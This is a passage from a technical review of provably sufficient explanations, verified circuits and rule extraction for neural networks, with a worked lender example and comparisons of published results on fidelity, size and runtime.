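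*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs. Suppose such a model approves an applicant with a margin of m, and freeing feature i can lower the score by at most dᵢ. Because the contributions add, we can safely free a group of features exactly when their drops total no more than m. We therefore find the smallest explanation by freeing features in order of increasing drop, stopping when the next one would push the total above m. This shortcut doesn't work for the lender's network, because h1 depends on x1 and x2 together.

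The researchers compared their method with the deletion algorithm on one medical and two financial datasets. Their method's explanations averaged 4.0, 3.8 and 5.6 features. The deletion algorithm's averaged 16.3, 3.8 and 9.5 when it freed the least sensitive features first, and 16.6, 12.4 and 15.6 when it freed them in a fixed order. Their method was faster on two datasets, but on the third it took 318 seconds per explanation, while the deletion algorithm took 250 or less.

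Bassan and colleagues also tried replacing each of the verifier's queries with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. On the two financial datasets, this cut the time to between 5 and 7 seconds and gave even smaller sets, but a verifier could prove only 31% and 25% of them sufficient. Additive models are considered easy to interpret from plots of each feature's contribution, and people usually draw those plots from samples too.

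### Why image classifiers need a small region

The lender's queries let every free feature vary over its full range. On an image, varying the free pixels that much could produce a different picture, so the algorithm would have to fix most of them. The queries would also be harder, since checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete and a verifier's bounds usually loosen as the region grows. Researchers therefore let each free pixel differ from its actual value by at most a small ε, and prove sufficiency only within that region.

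The explanation depends on ε. For the applicant at (1, 1, 0), ε = 0.1 lets each feature move by at most 0.1 within the range from 0 to 1. The score then never falls below 1.6, so the algorithm frees every feature and returns an empty set. An empty set means that no change within the region can alter the decision, not that the decision has no reasons. With ε = 0.4, the algorithm returns one feature, either x1 or x2 depending on the order. With ε = 1, it returns both.

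*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied the deletion algorithm to image classifiers in this way. Its datasets included MNIST (handwritten digits in 784 grey pixels) and GTSRB (colour photographs of traffic signs), which both recur throughout this research. Before starting, VeriX changes each pixel in turn and records how much the network's confidence moves. It then frees the least sensitive pixels first, to try to keep the explanation small. Each query had a 300-second limit.

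The explanations for MNIST, with ε at 5% of the pixel range, averaged 181 pixels and took 175 seconds each to compute. Those for GTSRB, with ε at 0.5%, averaged 357 pixels and took 854 seconds. Freeing pixels in random order raised the average size to 294 pixels for MNIST and 384 for GTSRB.

Many digit explanations included black background pixels because the network relied on the absence of white there to rule out other digits. In a handwritten 2, for instance, white pixels on the left could suggest a 0.

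Wu and colleagues proved that the set of features the algorithm returns is sufficient if the verifier is sound, and that no feature in the set can be removed if the verifier is also complete. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown", in which case the algorithm has to keep the feature. With a faster, incomplete verifier, the MNIST explanations grew from 181 pixels to 331. They were still sufficient, but they contained many pixels that nobody had shown to matter.

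They also compared VeriX with Anchors, a sampling method that looks for a set of features that almost always suffices. Anchors took only 13 seconds on MNIST and 26 on GTSRB, but returned larger sets, of 495 and 558 pixels. The researchers then laid 100 Anchors explanations from each dataset over 1,000 other images. The prediction stayed the same on all 1,000 images for only 37 of the MNIST explanations and 15 of the GTSRB ones. So explanations from Anchors often fail, but VeriX was not held to the same test. Its proofs cover changes of up to 5% or 0.5% per pixel, while the test replaced the whole background.

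The definition extends to networks that output a number. The researchers tested VeriX on a network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline, using images from a camera on the wing. Here a set of pixels is sufficient if fixing them keeps the estimate within a stated tolerance, δ.

### Making the search faster

Explaining an image takes hundreds of queries, so the obvious ways to save time are to make each query faster or to free several features with one query.

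In *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) speed up queries by trying interval arithmetic first. Exact solvers for ReLU networks often use linear constraints and a yes-or-no variable for each unit that records whether the unit is on. These variables cause most of the difficulty. For the applicant at (1, 1, 0), interval arithmetic settles the query about x3 without a solver, because it gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so y can only be 2. When x1 is free, it gives a range of [0, 2] for y, which is inconclusive, but it also shows that h1's input is never negative and h2's is never positive. This removes both yes-or-no variables, so the solver only has to minimise 2·x1.

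This method returns the same explanations as the exact method it speeds up, and it lets free features take any value in their range. The tested networks were tiny, with at most eight layers of up to 16 units. On the largest MNIST network, which had six layers of eight units, the average time per explanation fell from about 459 seconds to 126. On a dataset of smaller digit images, it fell from 19.5 seconds to 2.1. Explanations for several of the smallest networks took longer than before.

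Gomes and colleagues report that total solver time for 20 images on the largest MNIST network fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13 seconds. They describe their extra steps as minimal overhead, but the full run still took 2,513 seconds, nearly all of which must have been spent outside the solver.

Even if each of two features can be freed on its own, it may not be safe to free both at once. For the applicant at (1, 1, 0), again with ε = 0.4, the decision can't change if only x1 varies or if only x2 varies. But if both vary, the input can reach (0.6, 0.6, 0), where the score is 0.4 and the decision changes to a refusal.

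*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) solves this by calculating how much freeing each feature could help each rival class. For each rival, the method computes a linear upper bound on how far the rival's score can exceed the predicted class's score. This bound is normally negative at the actual input, and freeing a feature raises it by some amount. The method can free any group of features together if their combined increases don't push any rival's bound above zero.

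Their worked example has two rival classes with budgets of 10 and 20. Freeing each of three features uses (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3) of these budgets. The largest share of either budget that each feature uses is 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, so the method frees the third feature first. It can then free the first, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. It can't free the second as well, because the total for the first rival would reach 12, which exceeds its budget of 10.

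The bounds are loose if they allow for changes to every pixel at once, so FAME starts by allowing only a limited number of pixels to change. After freeing a batch, it recomputes the bounds for the smaller problem that remains and tries to free more. The resulting explanation is minimal only relative to these bounds, so a stronger verifier may free more pixels.

Boumazouza and colleagues report a 25-fold speed-up over VeriX+, the 2024 successor to VeriX, on a convolutional network for traffic signs, which applies small filters across an image. Their method took 7.4 seconds to find a set of features that may not be minimal, while VeriX+ took 185 seconds to find a minimal one. When they added a final exact search to ensure minimality, the combined method took 138 seconds, and its explanations averaged 322 features, compared with 338 for VeriX+ alone. On a convolutional network for MNIST, the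 combined method reduced the size from 160 features to 114 and the time from 57 seconds to 34. On a fully connected traffic-sign network, it reduced the time from 56 seconds to 9, but the explanations grew from 313 features to 333.

Boumazouza and colleagues also tried FAME on ResNet-2B, a deeper network that classifies small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. VeriX+ consistently ran out of time or memory on this network. A single round of FAME freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476 and took about 32 minutes per image. The full method, with a last check of the remaining pixels, freed only 241, which leaves an explanation of 783 pixels. The last check should only add to the freed pixels, and the researchers don't explain why the number went down.

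### Explanations when the verifier runs out of time

On larger networks, many queries end without an answer. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) ran the standard method on a seven-layer convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLUs, allowing 60 seconds per query. The method spent almost four hours on each MNIST image and returned 452 of the 784 pixels on average. It found no counterexamples, so every pixel in those explanations was kept because a query had timed out. The pixels were still proven sufficient, but none was shown to be necessary.

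Their alternative sorts the features into three groups. A feature is invariant if the verifier proves that it can vary safely, counterfactual if the verifier finds a counterexample, and unknown if time runs out. The standard method fixes unknown features at their actual values for the rest of the search, while this one leaves them free, which makes the region larger and counterexamples easier to find. The explanation consists of the counterfactual and unknown features and is still sufficient.

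On the same network, this method returned 457 pixels, including 207 with counterexamples, in 74 minutes instead of four hours. Its counterexamples prove less than those of the original algorithm, because unknown features may also have changed. De Palma and colleagues give a small example in which one feature is invariant under the standard method and counterfactual under the new one.

They combined this definition with an algorithm called FaVeX, which uses the similarity between consecutive queries. A verifier often settles a query by splitting it into cases where a particular ReLU is on or off. The next query usually differs by one free feature, so FaVeX can begin with the cases from the previous query, a technique known as incremental verification. FaVeX also starts each search for a counterexample from the input that came closest to changing the previous decision, and varies only the newly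 freed features. It tests features in large batches at first, then one at a time once the batches stop succeeding.

On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs, testing features in batches took an average of 477 seconds per explanation. Reusing cases cut this to 275 seconds, narrowing the search for counterexamples cut it to 55, and switching to single features cut it to 30. Reusing cases made almost no difference on the convolutional networks, where a split that was useful for one query was less likely to help with the next.

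| Network | Dataset | ε | Pixels in explanation | Of these, unknown | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ReLUs | MNIST | 0.1 | 71 | – | 21 s |
| 100 ReLUs | MNIST | 0.2 | 83 | – | 48 s |
| About 25,000 ReLUs | MNIST | 0.25 | 255 | 94 | 613 s |
| About 230,000 ReLUs | MNIST | 0.25 | 457 | 249 | 4,447 s |
| About 230,000 ReLUs | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 733 | 266 | 6,533 s |

These are averages for FaVeX, with the standard definition for the two smallest networks and the new one for the others. The researchers used 100 images for each of the small networks, but only ten for the network with 25,000 ReLUs and three for the largest. The largest network came from research on training networks to be easy to verify, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder.

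### From input features to circuits

The deletion algorithm also works on a network's internal components. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan start with every component, try removing them one at a time, and use a verifier to decide whether the rest still behaves like the full network. The components left at the end form a circuit that is proven to behave like the network.

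Removing a component requires a decision about what takes its place, because later units still expect a number from it. Patching means supplying that number. Zero patching uses 0, and mean patching uses the component's average output. A circuit C is faithful across a region, in the sense of this research, if for every input z in the region

|f_C(z) − f(z)| ≤ δ,

where f is the network's output, f_C is the circuit's output with the removed components patched, and δ is a tolerance. For networks with several outputs, a distance between the two lists of outputs takes the place of the absolute value.

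Verifiers normally check one network, but this condition compares two. The siamese encoding combines them into one larger network by placing a copy of the circuit beside the full network and connecting both to the same inputs. The verifier then tries to prove that the two sets of outputs never differ by more than δ.

For the lender, the circuit that keeps h1 and patches h2 with 0 outputs 2·h1. The network outputs 2·h1 − h2, so they differ by h2. This difference is 0 when x3 ≤ x1 and x3 − x1 otherwise, reaching 1 for an applicant with no income who requests the maximum. The circuit is therefore guaranteed to match the network exactly when x3 ≤ x1, but over the whole domain the guarantee is only that the error is at most 1, which is twice the approval threshold. For example, the network refuses the applicant at (0.6, 0.7, 1), but the circuit gives a score of 0.6, which would pass.

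Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds for this comparison because it treats the two copies of h1 as independent (the dependency problem). It bounds the difference only between −2 and 3, so the verifier needs a tighter method.

The error also depends on the choice of patch. If applicants are spread evenly over the cube, h2 averages 1/6. Mean patching then lowers the worst error from 1 to 5/6, but it introduces an error of 1/6 for every applicant with x3 ≤ x1, where the circuit previously matched the network exactly.

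The researchers define a second guarantee that doesn't rely on one arbitrary number. The circuit runs on a fixed reference input, while the removed components may take any values they could produce together for some input in the region. For all of these values, the output must stay within δ of the network's. The siamese encoding for this guarantee gives the two copies separate inputs. The full network receives any input in the region and passes the values of the removed components to the circuit. At the reference applicant (1, 1, 0), h2 could be anything from 0 to 1 if the region is the whole cube, so the circuit can be wrong by 1. In a region where nobody requests more than their income, h2 is always 0 and so is the error.

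The experiments used α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, and compared the proved circuits with circuits that the same deletion algorithm found using sampled inputs. The components were single units for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets. Each row is an average over 100 circuits, all using zero patching.

| Dataset | Size, sampled | Faithful across region, sampled | Time, sampled | Size, verified | Faithful across region, verified | Time, verified |
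|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 100% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 100% | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 100% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 100% | 180 s |

The 100% figures follow from the method, which keeps a removal only if it passes verification, so the circuit sizes are more informative. Most of the sampled circuits failed somewhere in the region, yet the verified ones had only 0.7 to 3.3 more components on average. The main drawback was running time, which rose from less than a second to between 3 and 50 minutes.

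The results were similar when the researchers tested circuits against a continuous range of patches. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean patching passed. All the verified circuits passed, and they were about the same size as the others. The slowest of these verified searches, on CIFAR-10, took 90 minutes on average.

### Components that cancel out

For input features, one deletion pass guarantees a minimal explanation, because fixing more features never makes a sufficient set insufficient. Circuits lack this property, since adding a component can make a faithful circuit unfaithful. The lender's equivalent second network shows the problem:

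y = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x3) − ReLU(x1 − x3)

For applicants with x3 ≤ x1, the last three terms cancel, so the first unit alone gives the exact score. But removing only one of the other three units changes the score by up to 1. With a small tolerance and zero patching, the deletion algorithm therefore restores each unit it tries to remove and returns all four. A user would conclude that every unit is essential, although removing those three together leaves the score unchanged.

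*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that a single pass returns a minimal circuit when the test is monotonic, meaning that a faithful circuit stays faithful when it gains components. The paper gives three conditions that together guarantee monotonicity: the test checks faithfulness across both inputs and patches, the region for patches contains the region for inputs, and any combination of values that the components can reach separately can also be reached together.

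That last condition is hard to meet. In the lender's original network, h1 can reach 1 only if income is 1, and h2 only if income is 0, so no applicant can bring both to 1. A user who hasn't checked the condition can rely on the circuit being faithful, but not on it being minimal.

The blocking-set method can measure how far a circuit is from the smallest possible size. When the test is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. The researchers listed blocking sets of up to three components and calculated the smallest collection of components that included at least one from each set. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this collection. In some runs, the deletion algorithm's circuit was the same size, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists.

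### Unrealistic inputs, rival explanations and scale

A verifier checks every input in the region, including those that would never occur. Suppose the repayment record of every real applicant is within 0.1 of their income. An income of 1 then guarantees a record of at least 0.9 and a score of at least 1.8, so x1 alone determines the decision at (1, 1, 0). Over the full cube, the explanation also needs x2, but only to exclude applicants who don't exist. Images have the same problem on a larger scale, because the region around a photograph includes versions in which every pixel has changed independently.

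The region can also leave out changes that do occur. An ε of 0.5% covers faint noise on a traffic sign, but not a shadow across it or a slight shift to the left. Wu and colleagues suggest choosing ε so that counterexamples come from the real distribution of inputs. But a single limit on each pixel can't describe that distribution, because it lets each pixel change independently of the others.

Rival explanations are common in practice because the algorithm's result depends on the order in which it frees features. De Palma and colleagues compared several orders on a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs. For the same images and the same ε, explanations averaged 852 pixels with VeriX's original order and 287 with their own order. All the explanations were sufficient. A good order is hard to choose in advance because, as Boumazouza and colleagues point out, choosing one requires knowing which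 features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

An explanation that fixes 457 of 784 pixels may be correct but too large for a person to do much with. Dividing the pixels into counterfactual and unknown helps somewhat. In one image from De Palma and colleagues, the counterfactual pixels covered a small area and showed a recognisable change from one digit to another.

Network size and architecture are the harder limits. On the largest network De Palma and colleagues tested, which has 17 million parameters, their method takes more than an hour per image, even though the network was trained to be easier to verify. They describe such networks as small compared with those in many real applications. Their method covers feedforward ReLU networks, and they expect other architectures to need further advances in verification. Those would include the transformers behind language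 models.

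## How are rules extracted from a network, and what does a fidelity score show?

Rule extraction aims to describe all of a network's decisions with one set of if-then rules, whereas each verified explanation in the last section accounts for a single decision. Decompositional methods derive the rules from the network's units and weights. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box, have it label many inputs, and learn rules from the labels. Most methods of either type provide no proof about the rules they return. Researchers usually report fidelity instead, which is the share of tested inputs on which the rules and the network agree.

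### Reading rules from units and weights

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) extracted rules from networks that were themselves built from rules. Their system, KBANN, takes rules that experts have written about a topic and builds a network with a unit for each conclusion. Large weights encode the conditions of each rule, and low-weight links to other inputs let training correct the experts' mistakes. The trained network must then be converted back into rules.

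The method assumes that every unit's output is close to 0 or 1, so each unit works like a yes-or-no condition. A unit is active when the weights of its true inputs add up to more than its bias, which is a threshold in this work. The method also assumes that training has not changed what the units mean, so they can keep the names the experts gave them.

One way to get rules from such a unit is to list every set of inputs whose combined weight is enough to activate it, but the number of possible sets doubles with each additional input. Towell and Shavlik noticed that many of the listed rules were variations on "at least M of these N conditions are true" and designed a method that looks for rules of that form directly.

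Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate rule extraction with a unit Z that has seven inputs and a bias of 10.9. Inputs A, C and F have weights close to 6, and B, D, E and G have weights close to 1.

1. Group the inputs with similar weights.
2. Give every input in a group the group's average weight, here 6.1 and 1.1.
3. Remove any group that makes no difference. One heavy input and all four light ones add up to 10.5, which is too little, while two heavy inputs alone add up to 12.2, which is enough. The light group can therefore go.
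4. Retrain the biases with the weights held fixed.
5. Write the unit as a weighted rule: Z is active if 6.1 times the number of true inputs among A, C and F exceeds 10.9.
6. Simplify the rule to "if 2 of {A, C, F}, then Z".

This replaces three ordinary rules, one for each pair. The saving can be much larger, since a single "5 of 10" rule replaces 252.

If inputs are always exactly 0 or 1, the arithmetic in step 3 makes the rule for Z exact. But the method also removes a group if no training example needs it. Suppose the bias were 10 instead of 10.9. One heavy input and all four light ones would then activate the unit. If no training example had that combination, the method would drop the light group and the rule would miss the case. Towell and Shavlik acknowledge that, short of copying a unit exactly, they have no way to limit how the rules differ from the network. In *Łukasiewicz Neural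 Networks Extended*, Leandro (2026) instead trains networks towards integer weights, so that many units correspond exactly to logical formulas.

Towell and Shavlik tested their method on two DNA problems. One was to recognise promoters, the short sequences where gene expression begins, and the other was to find splice junctions, the boundaries where cells cut and splice DNA sequences. On the training examples, the M-of-N rules agreed with the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. The method that lists sufficient sets produced more than 300 rules for each problem, and these agreed with the network 87% and 86% of the time.

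The M-of-N rules agreed with the network far less often when the network was wrong, in only 10% of those cases for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. The network made few mistakes on its training examples, so this hardly affected the overall score, but developers often want mistakes explained. The promoter task has only two classes, so whenever the rules disagreed with a wrong prediction, they gave the correct class and were a better description of the biology than of the network.

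### Querying the network as a black box

The M-of-N method works only on networks that meet its assumptions, which ordinary networks tend to violate. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, presents TREPAN, which grows a decision tree and needs only a model that can label inputs.

1. Have the network label its training examples, and use these labels in place of the true ones.
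2. Choose the leaf where a further split could raise fidelity most. This is the leaf with the largest product of two estimates: the share of inputs that reach it, and the share of those on which the tree disagrees with the network.
3. If too few examples reach the leaf, generate more. TREPAN draws each feature at random from its distribution in the training data, keeps to the conditions on the path, and has the network label the results.
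4. Split the leaf with the test that best separates the classes. The test may have the M-of-N form.
5. Query the network about each new branch. If nearly all the inputs there get the same class, make the branch a final leaf.
6. Stop when there is nothing left to split or the tree reaches its size limit.

An ordinary tree learner has fewer examples as it moves down the tree. TREPAN can generate any number of examples, and in the experiments it used at least 1,000 for every split. Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to 15 tests.

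| Dataset | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | Ordinary tree accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

The trees were more accurate than ordinary trees grown with the C4.5 program, so the network's labels were useful. But on the promoter data, the trees' decisions differed from the network's in about one case in seven.

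Step 5 resembles a statistical guarantee, but a false rule can pass it. In the experiments, TREPAN stopped splitting a branch once there was 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs there belonged to one class. The analyst's false rule for the lender is right on more than 99% of its box, so if TREPAN isolated that box, it would almost certainly stop splitting and label the whole box "approve".

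The check also applies to generated inputs, which can be unrealistic because TREPAN draws each feature separately. Suppose, as before, that every real applicant's repayment record is within 0.1 of their income. If each feature on its own is spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 81% of the queries at the top of the tree will combine income and repayment record in a way that no real applicant does. The fidelity scores in the table avoid this problem because Craven and Shavlik measured them on real test examples.

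### Extracting rules from deeper networks

Decompositional methods scale poorly with network depth. Older methods start with rules about the last hidden layer and rewrite each condition in terms of the previous layer. If a rule has five conditions and each is replaced by three alternatives, the result is 3⁵ = 243 rules, and rewriting those for the layer before multiplies the number again.

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) presents ECLAIRE, an algorithm that avoids this growth by translating a rule's whole condition at once.

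1. For one hidden layer, learn a decision tree that predicts the network's decision from that layer's outputs. Each branch is a rule about hidden units.
2. Take one of these rules and mark every training input that meets its condition.
3. Learn a second tree that predicts the marks from the original input features.
4. Turn each branch that predicts a mark into a rule with the same conclusion as the hidden-unit rule.
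5. Repeat for every rule and every hidden layer, and pool the results. A new input gets the class with the most votes, or a default class if no rule applies.

A sound rule about hidden units can produce false rules about applicants. In the lender's network, "if h1 ≥ 0.3 and h2 ≤ 0.1, approve" is sound because y is at least 0.5 whenever both conditions hold. In terms of the inputs, the conditions are x1 + x2 ≥ 1.3 and x3 − x1 ≤ 0.1. The second tree tests one feature at a time, so it can only approximate these sloping boundaries with steps. Any step that crosses a boundary includes applicants who don't meet the original conditions, and the network may refuse some of them.

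The method in *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses only one of the network's hidden layers, which the user chooses. For each class, it finds the units whose outputs best separate that class from the others, and gives each one a threshold that turns its output into a yes-or-no condition. A decision tree combines these conditions into rules. A separate step then describes each condition in terms of the input features, using another tree or a short formula. Geng and colleagues also applied the method to a small language model.

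The table compares four methods on the same datasets. Each cell gives fidelity, accuracy and the average number of rules. CGXPlain is a 2023 method by Hemker, Shams and Jamnik. XOR is an artificial dataset with ten features, in which the class depends on whether exactly one of the first two exceeds 0.5. The task in MB-ER and MB-HIST is to predict breast cancer subtypes from gene activity, and MAGIC comes from particle physics.

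| Dataset | Black-box tree | ECLAIRE | CGXPlain | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53.0%, 52.6%, 1 | 91.4%, 91.8%, 87 | 92.4%, 96.7%, 3.6 | 90.3%, 89.6%, 10.8 |
| MB-ER | 93.0%, 92.7%, 22 | 94.7%, 94.1%, 48 | 94.7%, 92.4%, 5.9 | 92.7%, 92.8%, 5.8 |
| MB-HIST | 89.3%, 87.9%, 13 | 89.4%, 88.9%, 30 | 89.1%, 89.4%, 5.2 | 92.0%, 90.7%, 3.6 |
| MAGIC | 85.4%, 82.8%, 58 | 87.4%, 84.6%, 396 | 91.5%, 84.4%, 7.4 | 90.8%, 84.6%, 6.0 |

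The black-box tree fails on XOR because neither of the two relevant features predicts the class on its own, so no first test looks useful. The other three methods benefit from using the hidden layers, which have already combined the features. ECLAIRE still needs 87 rules for a problem that four rules describe completely. The advantage of looking inside the network is much smaller on the real datasets. On letter recognition, a task with 26 classes, ECLAIRE's fidelity was 55.7%, below the black-box tree's 60.3%.

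Results also vary with the data. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) reports that ECLAIRE's rules were 99.5% accurate on one split of a dataset and about 65% accurate on another, with the same network design.

### What a fidelity score licenses

Let N(x) be the network's class for an input x, and R(x) the class that the rules give. Fidelity is the probability that R(x) = N(x) when x is drawn from a given distribution of inputs. The share of inputs in a sample for which R(x) = N(x) is an estimate of fidelity.

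If the rules and the network disagree on a fraction p of inputs, they agree on all n independent samples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 299, this is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A tester who sees no disagreement in 299 samples can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rules and the network disagree on at most 1% of inputs from the distribution sampled. A single disagreement in those 299 samples raises the limit to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 2,995 samples without a disagreement.

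The analyst's false rule satisfies the 1% bound because it disagrees with the network on only 0.625% of applicants in its box. A test of 100 random samples from the box misses every failure about half the time, and a test of 299 misses them all 15% of the time. A tester needs 478 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Sampling can prove the rule false by finding a failure, but it can't prove the rule sound, however many sampled applicants the rule and the network agree on.

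The bound also requires the tester to choose the rules before drawing the sample. Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity on the examples they had used for training and extraction, so the bound does not apply to their scores. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried various settings and reported only the best rule set for each method. A tester who uses a single sample to pick the best of 20 rule sets needs 597 agreements instead of 299 to support the same claim about the chosen set.

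Rules can have high fidelity without capturing anything about the network. The lender's network refuses about 74% of all applicants, so the rule "refuse everyone" has a fidelity of about 74%. On MB-ER, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a network that was 97.9% accurate. A tree they trained on the true labels, without using the network, was 91.1% accurate. The tree's fidelity to the network is therefore at least 89%, because the two must agree whenever both are right. ECLAIRE's fidelity of 94.7% is better, but by at most 5.7 points.

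The score also measures the whole rule set, not each rule. A rule that covers 1% of inputs could be wrong every time and lower the score by only one percentage point. In ECLAIRE, other rules may also outvote it, so its errors never affect the score. Wurm calls a set of rules contradictory if no network could obey all of them. If two of ECLAIRE's rules cover some of the same inputs but give different classes, the set is contradictory when read literally, and at least one of the rules is false. The vote still returns a single answer, which may well match the network's.

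### When the inputs change

A fidelity score applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. If the lender publishes the analyst's rule, applicants have a reason to get just above both thresholds and ask for as much as possible. Suppose the new applicants are spread evenly over incomes from 0.6 to 0.65, repayment records from 0.7 to 0.75 and requests from 0.9 to 1. Although neither the rule nor the network has changed, the rule predicts approval for all these applicants and the network refuses 98.6% of them.

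An old fidelity score can still be useful if we can limit how much the distribution of inputs has changed. If no input becomes more than k times as common as before, the rate of disagreement is at most k times the old rate. With k = 5, a bound of 1% becomes 5%. But the lender's new applicants all fall within 1/480 of the original box, so k is 480 and the bound becomes 480%, which is useless. Testers also rarely know k in advance. Stan notes that extracted rules can mislead when the data shift and that developers may have to extract them again.

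### Fidelity and the size of the rule set

Developers can often raise fidelity by adding rules, but larger rule sets are harder to read. On MiniBooNE, a large particle physics dataset, ECLAIRE reached 94.6% fidelity with about 1,485 rules, while a black-box tree reached 94.1% with 151. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that they could roughly halve the number of rules by using half the training data for extraction, losing no more than half a percentage point of fidelity.

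Longer rules also bring diminishing gains in fidelity. *AtomEx* (2026) extracts rules from image classifiers and measures a balanced version of fidelity, so a rule can't score well by always giving the more common answer. Its rules scored 95.98% with one condition, 98.67% with three and 98.95% with six. Decision trees built from the same image features peaked at 98.52% with three splits and scored slightly lower with six. *ReasonX* (2026) uses a surrogate tree with a fidelity of 92.1% and notes that deeper trees would score higher but produce more complex rules.

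The number of rules needed also depends on what a condition can express. No finite set of rules that compare single features with thresholds can match the lender's network everywhere, because the boundary between approval and refusal is sloped. If conditions can use weighted sums, two such conditions and a default are enough.

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) reports a large improvement in fidelity from choosing better conditions for the rules. It studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the articles in a citation network, and builds general rules from abductive explanations of single decisions. On the Cora dataset, its 77 rules had a fidelity of 90.7%, compared with 78.6% for the 318 rules of an earlier method, LogicXGNN. On PubMed, its 31 rules reached 99.9%, compared with 69.7% for LogicXGNN's 153. The abductive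 explanations come with proofs, but the general rules are supported only by their score on test nodes.

Comparisons of rule size need care because papers count conditions differently. Geng and colleagues report an average clause length of 6.8 conditions for NeuroLogic on XOR and 263 for ECLAIRE. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report an average of about three conditions per rule for ECLAIRE, and 87 rules of that length contain about 263 conditions in total. The same calculation reproduces ECLAIRE's figures on the other three datasets. Geng and colleagues therefore appear to compare NeuroLogic's average with ECLAIRE's total, which greatly overstates NeuroLogic's advantage in clause length. This doesn't affect the finding that NeuroLogic produces fewer rules.

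*CORTEX* (2025) describes a tree-based extractor that produced an average of 12 rules, each with about four conditions, on a credit dataset. It ranked second for the number of rules there but was less robust than other tree-based methods.

### Tree paths that are longer than the reason

Even a small decision tree can give needlessly long explanations. People usually explain a decision by listing the tests on the path from the root to the leaf. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) argue in *No silver bullet* that such a list can contain any number of unnecessary conditions.

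A decision tree might check ten warning signs in order and refuse an applicant as soon as it finds one. If an applicant has only the tenth sign, the path has ten conditions, nine for the absent signs and one for the sign that is present. The tree refuses everyone who has the tenth sign, so the other nine conditions are redundant. A longer list of signs would add more redundant conditions.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also give an example from a published tree for tic-tac-toe. For an input with the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, the only abductive explanation is the third and fifth features together. Once those two are fixed, the other three don't affect the decision, but a person would find that hard to see from the tree. Programs can find minimal reasons for trees efficiently, which Marques-Silva and Ignatiev consider a good argument for using trees.

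A redundant path is still a sound rule about the tree, though it covers fewer inputs than it could. Its extra conditions may mislead an applicant into thinking that the absence of the first nine signs counted against them. If the tree is a surrogate, even a minimal reason is proved only for the tree.

### What the field reports and what it leaves out

Stan's review, published in July 2026, covers 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025, of which 79 extract symbolic explanations from trained networks. The review finds that researchers evaluate extraction mainly on fidelity, coverage, size and how easy the rules are to understand. Evaluation methods differ so much between studies that results are hard to compare. The evidence in the review's tables of applications is mostly descriptive, such as "clear and sparse reasons for classification".

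Few studies have human participants, even though readability is the main argument for rules. Stan cites an experiment with 3,800 people in which those who could see inside a simple model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Measuring the size of a rule set is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether people understand it.

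The review also says little about proof. It cites a 2001 paper by Garcez and colleagues, which says that extraction from a large network may never be complete but should aim to be sound. The review's own definition is weaker and requires only that the rules approximate the network on a target distribution. It recommends that developers at least measure the fidelity, stability and complexity of extracted rules and monitor how the rules drift over time. None of these measurements can prove that a rule has no exceptions.

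Stan lists checking whether explanations are correct as an open problem in the field, and suggests testing extracted rules on data or using them to probe the network further. Either test could expose a false rule, but passing would only show that the rule held on more samples.

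## Can extracted rules be proved true of the network?

Wurm studies how hard it is to prove that an extracted rule has no exceptions. At least two earlier papers had already tried to verify extracted rules, though Wurm reports knowing of none. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995) presents a method for proving rules. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues learned rules about hidden units and proved some of them with a verifier in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Wurm's results are still useful because they show how hard the problem is for any such method.

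### Three questions about a set of rules

Wurm sorts rules by the conditions they can express.

- A propositional rule combines ranges for single features, such as x1 ≥ 0.7 and x2 ≥ 0.7.
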